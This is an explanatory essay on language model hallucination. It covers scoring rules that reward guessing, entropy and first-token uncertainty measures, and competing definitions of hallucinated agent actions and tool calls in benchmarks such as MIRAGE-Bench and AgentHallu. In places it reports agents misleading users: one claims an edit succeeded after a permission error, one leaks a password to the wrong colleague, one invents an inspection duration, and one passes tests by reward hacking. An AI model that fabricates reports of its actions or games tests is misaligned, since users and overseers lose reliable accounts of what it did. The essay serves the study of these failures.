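Language models also make errors that do not involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model rather than to missing facts.

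The choice of reference matters here too. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything in the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 bound covers both this definition and the one based on what is true, but only because it assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods. If the data often credit Edison with inventing the light bulb, repeating that claim is a hallucination only under the second definition.

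### How grading rewards guessing

The second half of the explanation is about why hallucinations survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1/365.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets ten of them right. With one point per correct answer, B wins by 70 to 60, although it gave 30 wrong answers and A gave none. If each wrong answer lost a point, A would win by 60 to 40.

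Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the software test SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Language models grade several of these benchmarks and may sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right, which would reward bluffing even more.

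They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
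|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school examinations and earlier hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, because one more specialised test would do little to offset dozens that reward guessing. They also want the model to be given the target in advance. If the penalty is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one could score better, depending on the size of the penalty. A single model that is given the target can adjust to it and do well at every level. Researchers can check whether it does so by varying the target, *t*. When *t* is 0.9, for example, more than 90 per cent of the answers it gives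 should be right.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the PreciseWikiQA results from HalluLens, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Llama 3.1 405B (53 per cent against 32), but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers gives Llama a score of about 20 and GPT-4o about 9.

The mathematics is simple and sound, but it only establishes the best strategy for maximising a model's score, not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from benchmark grading. That amount depends on how strongly developers select models for their scores and on what they reward during training, which need not resemble a public benchmark. Kalai and colleagues support their case with the survey of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different penalties and compare their wrong answers.

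The right target also depends on the use. A traveller might welcome a guess about when a terminal opened, but not about when a flight leaves. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark and accept somewhat arbitrary targets instead.

### Abstention in recent models

Anthropic reports a trade-off of this kind between two of its models. On factual questions answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers, so it would look better on accuracy alone, but it also gives more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a net score of correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is the same as a target of 0.5. If the newer score works the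 same way, Mythos 5.1 gave roughly one extra wrong answer for each extra right one.

Scores also depend on how developers run a model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports the highest score from any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes an internal hallucination benchmark, does not always explain its evaluations properly. More effort could change how often a model abstains as well as how often it is right. The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are therefore most useful when they come from the same stated setting.

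### Token entropy and semantic entropy

A model that abstains when it is unsure needs some measure of how unsure it is. The simplest is token entropy. If *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*, then

*H*ₜ = −Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. In the first section's example, the four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The entropy is 1.21 nats, compared with 1.39 if all four were equally likely.

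High token entropy may only mean that there are several ways to say the same thing. The travel assistant could begin with "XY117", "Your" or "The" and give the same departure time. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question *N* times, with random sampling.
2. Group the answers by meaning into clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ. The usual test is whether two answers entail each other.
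3. Compute the entropy of the clusters:

SE = −Σⱼ (|*C*ⱼ|/*N*) log(|*C*ⱼ|/*N*).

Suppose the travel assistant has no lookup tool and answers from memory. The flight leaves at 08:25.

| Ten answers to "When does XY117 leave?" | Semantic entropy (nats) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 08:25 six times, 08:55 three times, 09:10 once | 0.90 | 4 |
| 08:55 six times, 09:10 three times, 08:25 once | 0.90 | 9 |
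| 08:25 ten times | 0 | 0 |
| 08:55 ten times | 0 | 10 |

The entropy in the first row is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90. The second row has the same entropy because entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which of them is right. Each question gets a single score, so the right and wrong answers within a row share the same score.

Disagreement among a model's answers can also be harmless. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about jury sizes, which differ between jurisdictions. Since 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct, a model could give all four and have high semantic entropy without making a mistake.

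### What the first token reveals

Token entropy is most useful at the start of a hallucinated span. Snel and Oh calculated it for responses in RAGTruth from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. Entropy distinguished the first token of a marked span from unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. For later tokens in the span, every signal they tried was only slightly better than guessing.

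This makes sense if the first token of a hallucination constrains the ones that follow. When a model invents a court case, many surnames may be plausible, so the entropy of the first token is high. The "v." that follows is almost certain, although it is part of the same invented name. A detector based on entropy could therefore flag the start of a hallucination and miss most of it. Even the first token is unreliable within a single response, because the results varied widely between responses. The results also depend on where annotators started each span, and RAGTruth's annotators often marked more text than the smallest correction would change.

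In short answers, the first token can do the work of many samples. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the first token with real content, skipping prefixes such as "Answer:". They compute its entropy *H* over the 100 most probable candidates and define first-token confidence as

φ = 1 − *H*/log 100.

They compared φ with a method that samples ten more answers and measures the share that agree in meaning with the original. This method is simpler than semantic entropy but uses the same kind of evidence. The test used 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right.

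| Measure | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching agreement, which takes more computation. Combining the two added only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the ten extra answers mostly provide the same information as first-token confidence.

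This measure probably would not work for the travel assistant. Its answer begins with "XY117", which it can copy from the question, and any uncertainty about the time appears several tokens later. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual answers and do not expect the measure to catch confident falsehoods.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on RAGTruth and the three new HalluLens tasks, using three small models from 2023. Most measures worked moderately or well on short questions, but their scores on RAGTruth were much closer to chance. The best measure often differed between tasks.

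In Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth responses, token count predicted hallucinations better than every uncertainty measure, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best measure. Hallucinations appeared in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of responses and 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Longer responses have more chances for error, so a measure that rises with length can seem to detect hallucinations without identifying any uncertainty.

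### When every answer agrees

Pawar and colleagues measured how often semantic entropy gives no signal of a hallucination because all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions and usually sampled ten answers to each question. Among the questions on which a model hallucinated, the share whose answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39 per cent for ambiguous trivia to 99 per cent for summaries of invented financial texts.

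This is partly because they put answers in the same cluster if the texts' numerical representations were similar enough, instead of testing whether the answers entailed each other. Two summaries that differ in only one figure can therefore end up in the same cluster even though they disagree, and so can two readings of a handwritten cheque that differ in one digit.

Their results for GPT-5.4 support this interpretation. The table compares ordinary semantic entropy, which sorts answers into clusters, with a graded version that uses how similar the answers are. The last column shows token uncertainty. For this model, it reflects only how much average token confidence varied between answers, because OpenAI's software returned only one candidate per token.

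| Questions | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Graded version (AUROC) | Token uncertainty (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous trivia (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On the financial summaries and cheques, ordinary semantic entropy was no better than guessing, while the graded version did fairly well. The answers must have differed in ways the clusters did not capture. But with GPT-4.1-mini, the graded version scored only 0.468 on the financial summaries.

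Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when the answers form one cluster. On six of the seven sets of questions, token uncertainty in these cases was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for others. But depending on the set, 21 to 56 per cent of the hallucinated cases had lower token uncertainty than the median case without a hallucination. For these, both the single cluster and the low token uncertainty suggested that the answer was sound.

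It makes sense to combine the measures. A classifier trained on both kinds of signal had or tied for the best score in 11 of 26 comparisons and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. However, Pawar and colleagues needed answers already labeled for hallucination to train it.

### Confident falsehoods

A system that abstains usually does so when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. Confident errors limit how far this can reduce the error rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of zero and 90 of those 600 are wrong. No threshold can separate the 90 wrong answers from the 510 correct ones, because all 600 have the same score. If answers with higher entropy are wrong at least as often, any threshold that lets the system answer some questions leaves an error rate of at least 15 per cent among the answers it gives.

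Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested small models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions had a semantic entropy close to zero, and these included both correct answers and hallucinations. On biomedical questions, with entropy alone determining which ones it answered, Ministral 8B could not reach low error rates while still answering a useful share.

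Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. The combination usually worked better than entropy alone, although it did not reliably improve on semantic entropy for the hardest medical questions. The probe could separate answers with the same entropy because it had learned from examples that someone had marked right or wrong by comparing them with a reference.

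Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities. Suppose the airline moves XY117 from 08:25 to 08:55 overnight, and the assistant answers "08:25" from memory on both days. The model and the question haven't changed, so the token entropy and semantic entropy are the same on both days, even though the answer was true on the first day and false on the second. If hallucination is judged against the facts, it therefore can't be defined by any calculation from the model's probabilities alone.

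When output is judged against the context, changing a document can change the model's probabilities, but the model can still misread the document with complete confidence. For example, if a tool result gives a time of 08:25 and the assistant reports 08:55 on every attempt, its semantic entropy is zero even though every answer contradicts the tool result.

A model's uncertainty is evidence that its answer may be a hallucination. Developers can use it to decide which answers to check first, or when the model should search for a document or decline to answer. How strong this evidence is depends on the model and the task, and developers can find out only by testing it against labels based on a reference.

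A narrower definition can still include uncertainty as one condition. For example, "confabulation" in its narrower sense means an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. Semantic entropy helps show whether an answer is arbitrary, but deciding whether it is wrong still requires a reference. If a model gave the same wrong departure time ten times, its answers would be hallucinations but not confabulations.

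## When an agent's action counts as a hallucination

Researchers wrote most definitions of hallucination for statements, which can be true or false. Agents also take actions, such as clicks and payments, which can't be true or false. Suppose the travel assistant gains a reservation tool and calls it for XY117 after the lookup tool has returned 0 free seats. The call doesn't state that a seat is free, but it only makes sense if one is. An evaluator therefore has to identify the assumption behind an action in order to judge it.

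Under Liu, Gangal and colleagues' reference-world definition, a click on a missing button implies the false claim that the button exists. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) has a similar rule for actions that affect security. It counts an action's precondition as unsupported if the agent treats it as true when it is false, absent or drawn only from untrusted content. An invented recipient changes whether a payment should go ahead, whereas an invented object in a picture caption may change nothing. Detectors such as *StateMirror* (2026) can test some preconditions before the action runs.

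The context also grows with every step, so the same click can be right at step 3 and wrong at step 4. The agent's mistakes enter the context, and later steps may rely on them.

### Four definitions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's context into the task instructions, the history of its actions and their results, and what it currently observes, such as a web page. An action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to any of these. Examples include acting on a wish that the user never expressed, repeating a completed step and clicking a button that isn't on the page. The paper also describes hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. If an agent picks a button at random because it doesn't know the software, its action is wrong but isn't a hallucination.

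The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider definition. It covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. The causes it discusses include steps in the wrong order, redundant messages between agents and a distorted camera lens.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, start from the result. They consider only trajectories that end in a coherent, plausible answer. Write *y*(τ) for the answer that trajectory τ produces and *y*₀ for the correct answer. The trajectory counts as hallucinated if

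*y*(τ) ≠ *y*₀.

To find the step responsible, imagine replacing step *t* with a correct version and letting the agent continue from there. Call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The candidates are the steps whose correction rescues the answer:

*H*(τ) = {*t* : *y*(τ) ≠ *y*₀ and *y*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = *y*₀}.

The responsible step is the earliest step in the set *H*(τ), written min *H*(τ). This set can be empty. Suppose steps 2 and 5 contain separate errors, either of which would make the answer wrong. If the agent still makes the second error after someone corrects the first, correcting either step alone does not fix the answer. The trajectory is then a hallucination, but no step is responsible for it.

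Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, judge each step of industrial agents that monitor equipment and arrange maintenance. Let *g*ₜ be the agent's thought or action at step *t*, *E*ₜ the tool results from earlier steps, *K* the task specification and *r*ₜ the role of the agent taking the step. The step is a hallucination if

*g*ₜ ⊭ *E*ₜ or *g*ₜ ⊭ *K* or *g*ₜ ⊭ *r*ₜ,

where ⊭ means that the step includes something the reference doesn't contain or imply, or that it breaks a constraint. In one trajectory, a user asks whether the water flow in a cooling unit, Chiller 6, was abnormal in a certain week. The anomaly detector returned an empty result, and the summarising agent reported that there were anomalies.

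Read literally, the formula is too strict. An agent has no tool results at the first step, so it would be hallucinating even if it merely repeated the name "Chiller 6" from the user's question. Badave and colleagues presumably mean that the evidence, the task and the role must together justify the step.

They distinguish five types of hallucination. A factual hallucination contradicts the data, a referential one refers to something that never happened in the trajectory, and a logical one draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. In a procedural hallucination, the agent skips, reorders or invents a required step. In a scope hallucination, it exceeds its role.

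### A message to the wrong person

One case in MIRAGE-Bench comes from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. An agent had to tell several colleagues that their old passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it should have clicked button 57 and then typed "mark_johnson" to open the chat with Mark Johnson. Instead, it put the name inside the click command, and the page stayed on the chat with Mike. Acting as if it had switched chats, the agent sent Mike the message meant for Mark, including Mark's password.

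Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the failed click to poor knowledge of web pages, so they count it as wrong but not as a hallucination. They count the message as a hallucination because the page still showed Mike's name. Lin and colleagues would count both steps as hallucinations, since their definition includes tool calls with incorrect arguments as well as false beliefs that a step has succeeded.

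Under the AgentHallu definition, the failed click is responsible if the task fails. A correct click would have opened Mark's chat, where the same message would have been harmless. But suppose the agent later noticed its mistake and wrote to Mark as well. If the final check covered only whether Mark had received his message, the trajectory would contain no hallucination, although Mike would still have Mark's password.

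Badave and colleagues classify the message as a hallucination because the evidence contradicts the agent's assumption. How they classify the failed click depends on whether the task specification includes the correct command format.

The choice of step affects what a developer would repair. Teaching the agent the right click command fixes one cause of the leak. In this case the MIRAGE-Bench verdict leads to a better repair, which is teaching the agent to read the page before sending a message. That also protects against other causes, such as a slow network or a button that doesn't respond.

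### A careless plan and a lucky guess

Now suppose the travel assistant has to book a flight and a hotel. It knows that the hotel gives no refunds and that the flight has one seat left, yet it books the hotel first. By the time it tries to book the flight, someone else has taken the seat. The assistant planned badly, but it had no false beliefs.

In another case from MIRAGE-Bench, an agent asks a manager to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. The manager asks how long this will last. Nothing in the agent's context gives the answer, but the agent replies that the inspection should take one to two weeks. If the inspection then took ten days, the reply would be a lucky guess.

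| Definition | Failed click | Message to Mike | Careless booking | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Yes, as the responsible step | No, as an earlier step is responsible | Yes, if the assistant presents the trip as complete | No, if the final result is right |
| Badave and colleagues | Depends on the task specification | Yes | Only if the task sets the order | Yes |

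The lucky guess exposes a conflict within the MIRAGE-Bench definition. The reply is unfaithful to the context, which makes it a hallucination. But the definition also treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues define as leading to an unwanted or failed outcome, and this reply did no harm. The sensible fix is to drop the subset claim, because the agent had no better grounds for its answer than if the inspection had taken two months, and its next guess may be wrong. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in a working agent system, likewise defines fabrication by its lack of grounding, even when it happens to be accurate.

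Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, propose a different test for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Let *s* be the information available to the agent, π(*a* | *s*) the probability that it gives to action *a*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the expected return from taking *a* and then acting as well as possible. If *b* is the best action, *a* is a hallucination when

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*b* | *s*) and *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ,

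where δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. The test is fair to the agent because it uses only what the agent could see. If a page looks the same whether or not a seat is free, an agent that finds out too late has not hallucinated. But the careless hotel booking does count, because booking the flight first was clearly better. The formula measures overconfident bad decisions, whether or not a false belief caused them.

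### Which definitions are too wide

The survey's definition is the widest, and it makes "hallucination" mean little more than "error". A developer who hears that an agent hallucinated can't tell whether to retrain the model or replace a camera. The definition also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' own remark that agent hallucinations arise within the agent's cognitive processes, since it includes errors caused by a distorted lens, which is outside those processes.

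The AgentHallu definition is too broad because it includes any plausible wrong answer, whether the agent invented a fact, failed to call a tool or relied on incorrect information from the user. It is also too narrow because it excludes any invented fact that did not make the result wrong.

Badave and colleagues come closer, and their instructions to annotators are more careful than their formula. Failure, repetition or a poor choice of tool does not count as a hallucination by itself. But a scope hallucination can consist of entirely correct content from the wrong agent, which is better described as a breach of permissions. Their labels also follow task failure closely, since 90.0 per cent of trajectories that did not complete the task were labelled as containing a hallucination, compared with 2.3 per cent of those that did. Hallucinations may have caused many of those failures, but annotators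 who tended to label failures as hallucinations would have produced similar figures.

MIRAGE-Bench does not count poor planning as hallucination, but its category for instructions includes agents that understand their situation correctly. For example, Zhang, Sun and colleagues class it as a hallucination when an agent notices that it cannot send a file and asks the user to do it. They concede that such an agent does not imagine success. Its fault is giving up too early, which is different from hallucinating.

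A narrower definition would fit these cases better: an action is a hallucination if it depends on something that the agent treats as established but that its context contradicts or does not support. Under this definition, the message to Mike and the lucky guess are hallucinations, but the careless booking is not, nor is a click the agent makes to find out whether a button works.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents. An agent hallucinates if it adds a requirement or assumption that nothing supports, such as a nonexistent compression library. If it exploits a gap in the tests to pass them without doing the job, it is reward hacking.

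A customer who has lost money doesn't care which kind of error caused the loss, but this is a weak reason to define hallucination widely, because "failure" already covers all of these errors. A stronger objection to the narrow definition is that an action alone rarely shows what the agent believed. Judges therefore rely on the agent's written reasoning, which is also model output and may not reflect what led to the action. The same objection applies to Liu, Gangal and colleagues' separation of false beliefs from other errors.

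### Frozen decision points

An agent's path can differ from run to run, which makes its errors hard to reproduce. Zhang, Sun and colleagues deal with this by freezing the moment of decision:

1. They ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for situations that tend to produce hallucinations, such as a colleague's unanswerable question or a goal that the software cannot achieve.
2. They picked steps where the context already held enough information for a faithful decision, and saved everything the model had received.
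3. They created variations. In some, o4-mini wrote new questions from the colleague. In others, they replaced the new page with a copy of the previous one, so that the last action appeared to have had no effect.
4. They gave each saved context to the models under test and asked only for the next step.

o4-mini then read each model's reasoning and action and classed the step as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. A step is incomplete if, for example, the agent scrolls down to look for a missing field instead of reporting that it doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of steps classed as hallucinated for four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column also includes unclear instructions and flawed histories.

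| Model | Unanswerable question | Last action had no effect | Impossible goal | Pop-up | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.1 | 20.5 | 45.7 | 15.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.7 | 46.2 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 38.5 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worst on tasks with impossible goals. In one such task, the user wants a list sorted by "Company eye", a column that does not exist. An agent based on GPT-4o selected the "Company" column, although it could have reported the problem.

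Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose moments at which hallucinations were likely, so these rates do not measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. The small differences between models, such as the 1.5-point gap between Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, are also unreliable. The verdicts of o4-mini, which judged the steps, matched those of human annotators on 75.6 per cent of 160 samples. When o4-mini judged the steps again with random sampling switched on, 84.9 per cent of its verdicts matched its earlier ones in one run and 81.9 per cent in another.

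Freezing the context also leaves out what the agent would do next. An agent that searches for the answer to Sarah's question might soon conclude that it has to ask someone, or it might make up a figure, but the snapshot ends before either could happen.

### Finding the step that went wrong

AgentHallu tests whether a model can find the step that caused an error in a finished trajectory. It has 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 have a wrong final answer. Ten annotators with training in AI traced each error to its origin, using worked solutions and suggestions from language models.

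Before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases on whether a trajectory was hallucinated. This is unsurprising, because they could compare the final answer with the correct one. They agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9 per cent of cases, and the suggestions may have raised that figure by drawing them towards the same step.

The table shows how often four models picked the step that the annotators had settled on.

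| Model | Correct step, all cases (%) | Correct step, tool-use cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 8.7 | 7.2 |

The five proprietary models averaged 11.6 per cent on tool-use cases. (The paper's introduction gives 11.6 as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but its results table gives that model 14.6.) GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did worse than random choice. Tool-use errors include missing calls, wrong arguments and unnecessary calls, so a judge has to track the tools' state at each step. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that this is harder than spotting a false sentence.

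GPT-5's score rose from 32.7 to 42.7 per cent, slightly above Gemini's best, when it received the trajectory one step at a time and stopped at the first error. This used more than three times as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse on longer trajectories. When given the whole trajectory at once, it found the step with the error in 40.3 per cent of trajectories with up to five steps and 23.9 per cent of those with eleven or more.

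Liu, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by removing every trajectory on which four judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed. The scores therefore probably understate how well these models would do on a typical set of agent errors.

Badave and colleagues found a similar difference between detecting a hallucination and describing it. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 68.3 per cent of 225 trajectories from six models. A judge model reached the same yes-or-no verdict in 78.6 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.456 because hallucinations were so common. Agreement on individual types ranged from 0.656 for scope hallucinations to 0.176 for referential ones. A judge has to check the whole trajectory to recognise a referential hallucination, because it has to notice that a supposed earlier event never took place.

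### How errors spread

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) study agents that search the web and write reports. They use a separate category, propagation hallucination, for planned actions that look reasonable by themselves but build on an earlier hallucinated claim. For example, an agent might invent a company's merger and then search for the merged firm's chief executive.

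On 100 deliberately difficult queries, such actions made up between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent of each agent's planned actions. These low rates exclude false claims that follow from earlier false claims, which Zhan and colleagues count separately. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the trajectory. This is partly expected, because an early error has more later steps to affect. The links between errors are also only probable, because Zhan and colleagues often inferred them from one claim implying another.

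*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain of agents in which errors can persist, fade or get worse. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested medical models with missing, delayed or contradictory information. These problems barely increased the number of new unsupported claims, but they made models more likely to keep using unsupported claims they had already made.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed individual errors through a chain of four agents. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes, a writer agent turns them into prose and a reviewer agent checks the result for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion when the filing has $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions,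 and the reviewer approves the report.

Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, judging without the filings, detected 72.0 per cent of them at that point but only 50.9 per cent in the final report. In the final report, 23.7 per cent went undetected by both GPT-4o and a program that compared the figures with reference values.

In a separate test, 60.7 per cent of the false figures remained when there were no checks, 58.4 per cent when there was a check at the end and 16.2 per cent when there was a check after every agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is uneven because the final check could flag errors but not correct them, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back for correction might have done much better.

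### Faithful to a corrupted context

The analyst agent in this chain received a false figure and calculated correctly from it. Like an answer based on one of FaithEval's false passages, its output is faithful to its context but false when checked against an outside reference, in this case the filing.

The two verdicts are compatible because one applies to the analyst agent's step and the other to the whole system. The step is not a hallucination, but the system was supposed to report the filing and failed to. A developer needs both verdicts to choose a fix, because retraining the agent to follow its input more closely would achieve nothing, while giving it access to the filing might help.

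Wu argues for the system-level view using evidence from a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. Four ended in fabricated messages to the user.

One case began when a malformed character in some web text caused a request to fail. A logging function then wrote the error messages to the place where the next program expected data. A model that was supposed to find themes across the user's notes received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Sending the log messages to the proper channel was enough to keep them from reaching the model.

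In another incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history. The user later asked an unrelated question, and the model responded with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, the model received a list of research papers and announced a software release that had not happened.

Wu concludes that in all four cases the model behaved as its training had shaped it, and that the polluted context was at fault. This is only partly convincing. In the remaining incident, the model's call had failed, and an ordinary script, not the model, wrote the misleading text. In the first incident, the corrupted notes contained only error messages, and a faithful reply would have reported that. The model instead inferred a crisis at Hugging Face, which the messages did not imply. It therefore hallucinated relative to its context, though the system made this much more likely by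 giving it the wrong material.

The evidence also has limits. Wu owns and operates the system, no independent annotator checked the classification, and a language model helped write the incident reports and draft the paper. The incidents show that this kind of failure happens in practice, but not how common it is in other systems.

When an agent acts on a corrupted context, it helps to check whether the context contained signs of the corruption, because ignoring such signs is unfaithful to the context. The agent that wrote to Mike could see Mike's name on the page, and Wu's model could see that its "notes" were error messages. The analyst agent had no sign that $71.2 billion was wrong, so it was not unfaithful in this way.

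The hardest case is an agent that relies on its own earlier invention. If everything in the context counts as support, an agent can invent a fact at step 2 and still count as faithful when it uses that fact at step 3. Badave and colleagues avoid this by counting only tool results as evidence, not the agent's earlier thoughts. Their rule works for a single agent, but in a chain of agents, one agent's invention can reach the next in the same form as a real tool result. The receiving agent can tell them apart only if the system records where each piece of information came from. Singh and Pawar's agents received no such record, so the analyst agent could not tell whether anyone had checked the $71.2 billion figure against the filing.

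## Hallucinated tool calls and false reports of tool results

An agent that uses a tool can make an error in the call, in its report of the result, or both. The travel assistant might look up "XY177", a flight that does not exist, or look up XY117 correctly and then give the wrong departure time. The annotation rules of *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, treat these errors separately. In one example, an agent with permission only to read a page tries to edit its title, receives a permission error and tells the user that the title has changed. The attempted edit is one fault and the false report is another. If the agent had told the user about the permission error, the attempted edit would be the only fault.

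### Calls that depend on false conditions

A call can only work if certain conditions hold. Running a script called "reproduce.py", for example, requires a file of that name in the current folder. *StateMirror*, a paper on coding agents and the checker it introduces, uses such conditions to define a hallucinated tool call. Let φ(*a*) be the set of conditions that action *a* presupposes, and *s* the state of the environment just before the action. Then

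*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*},

and the call is hallucinated if *H*(*a*, *s*) contains at least one condition. In one case, an agent's code imported "DVC" from a software package called dvc. The package existed but contained nothing called DVC. In another, an agent wanted to search lines 100 to 1200 for a term, but the search tool expected a file name in that position, and no file was called "100".

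The developers studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. They used error messages to find suspect calls, and two annotators compared each one with the state of the files when the call was made. They confirmed 9,595 of 120,801 calls as hallucinated. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
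| Hallucinated calls per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Hallucinated calls as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Average calls per run | 30 | 16 |

Failed runs were almost twice as long, which probably explains much of the gap in the first row. The rates per call are much closer.

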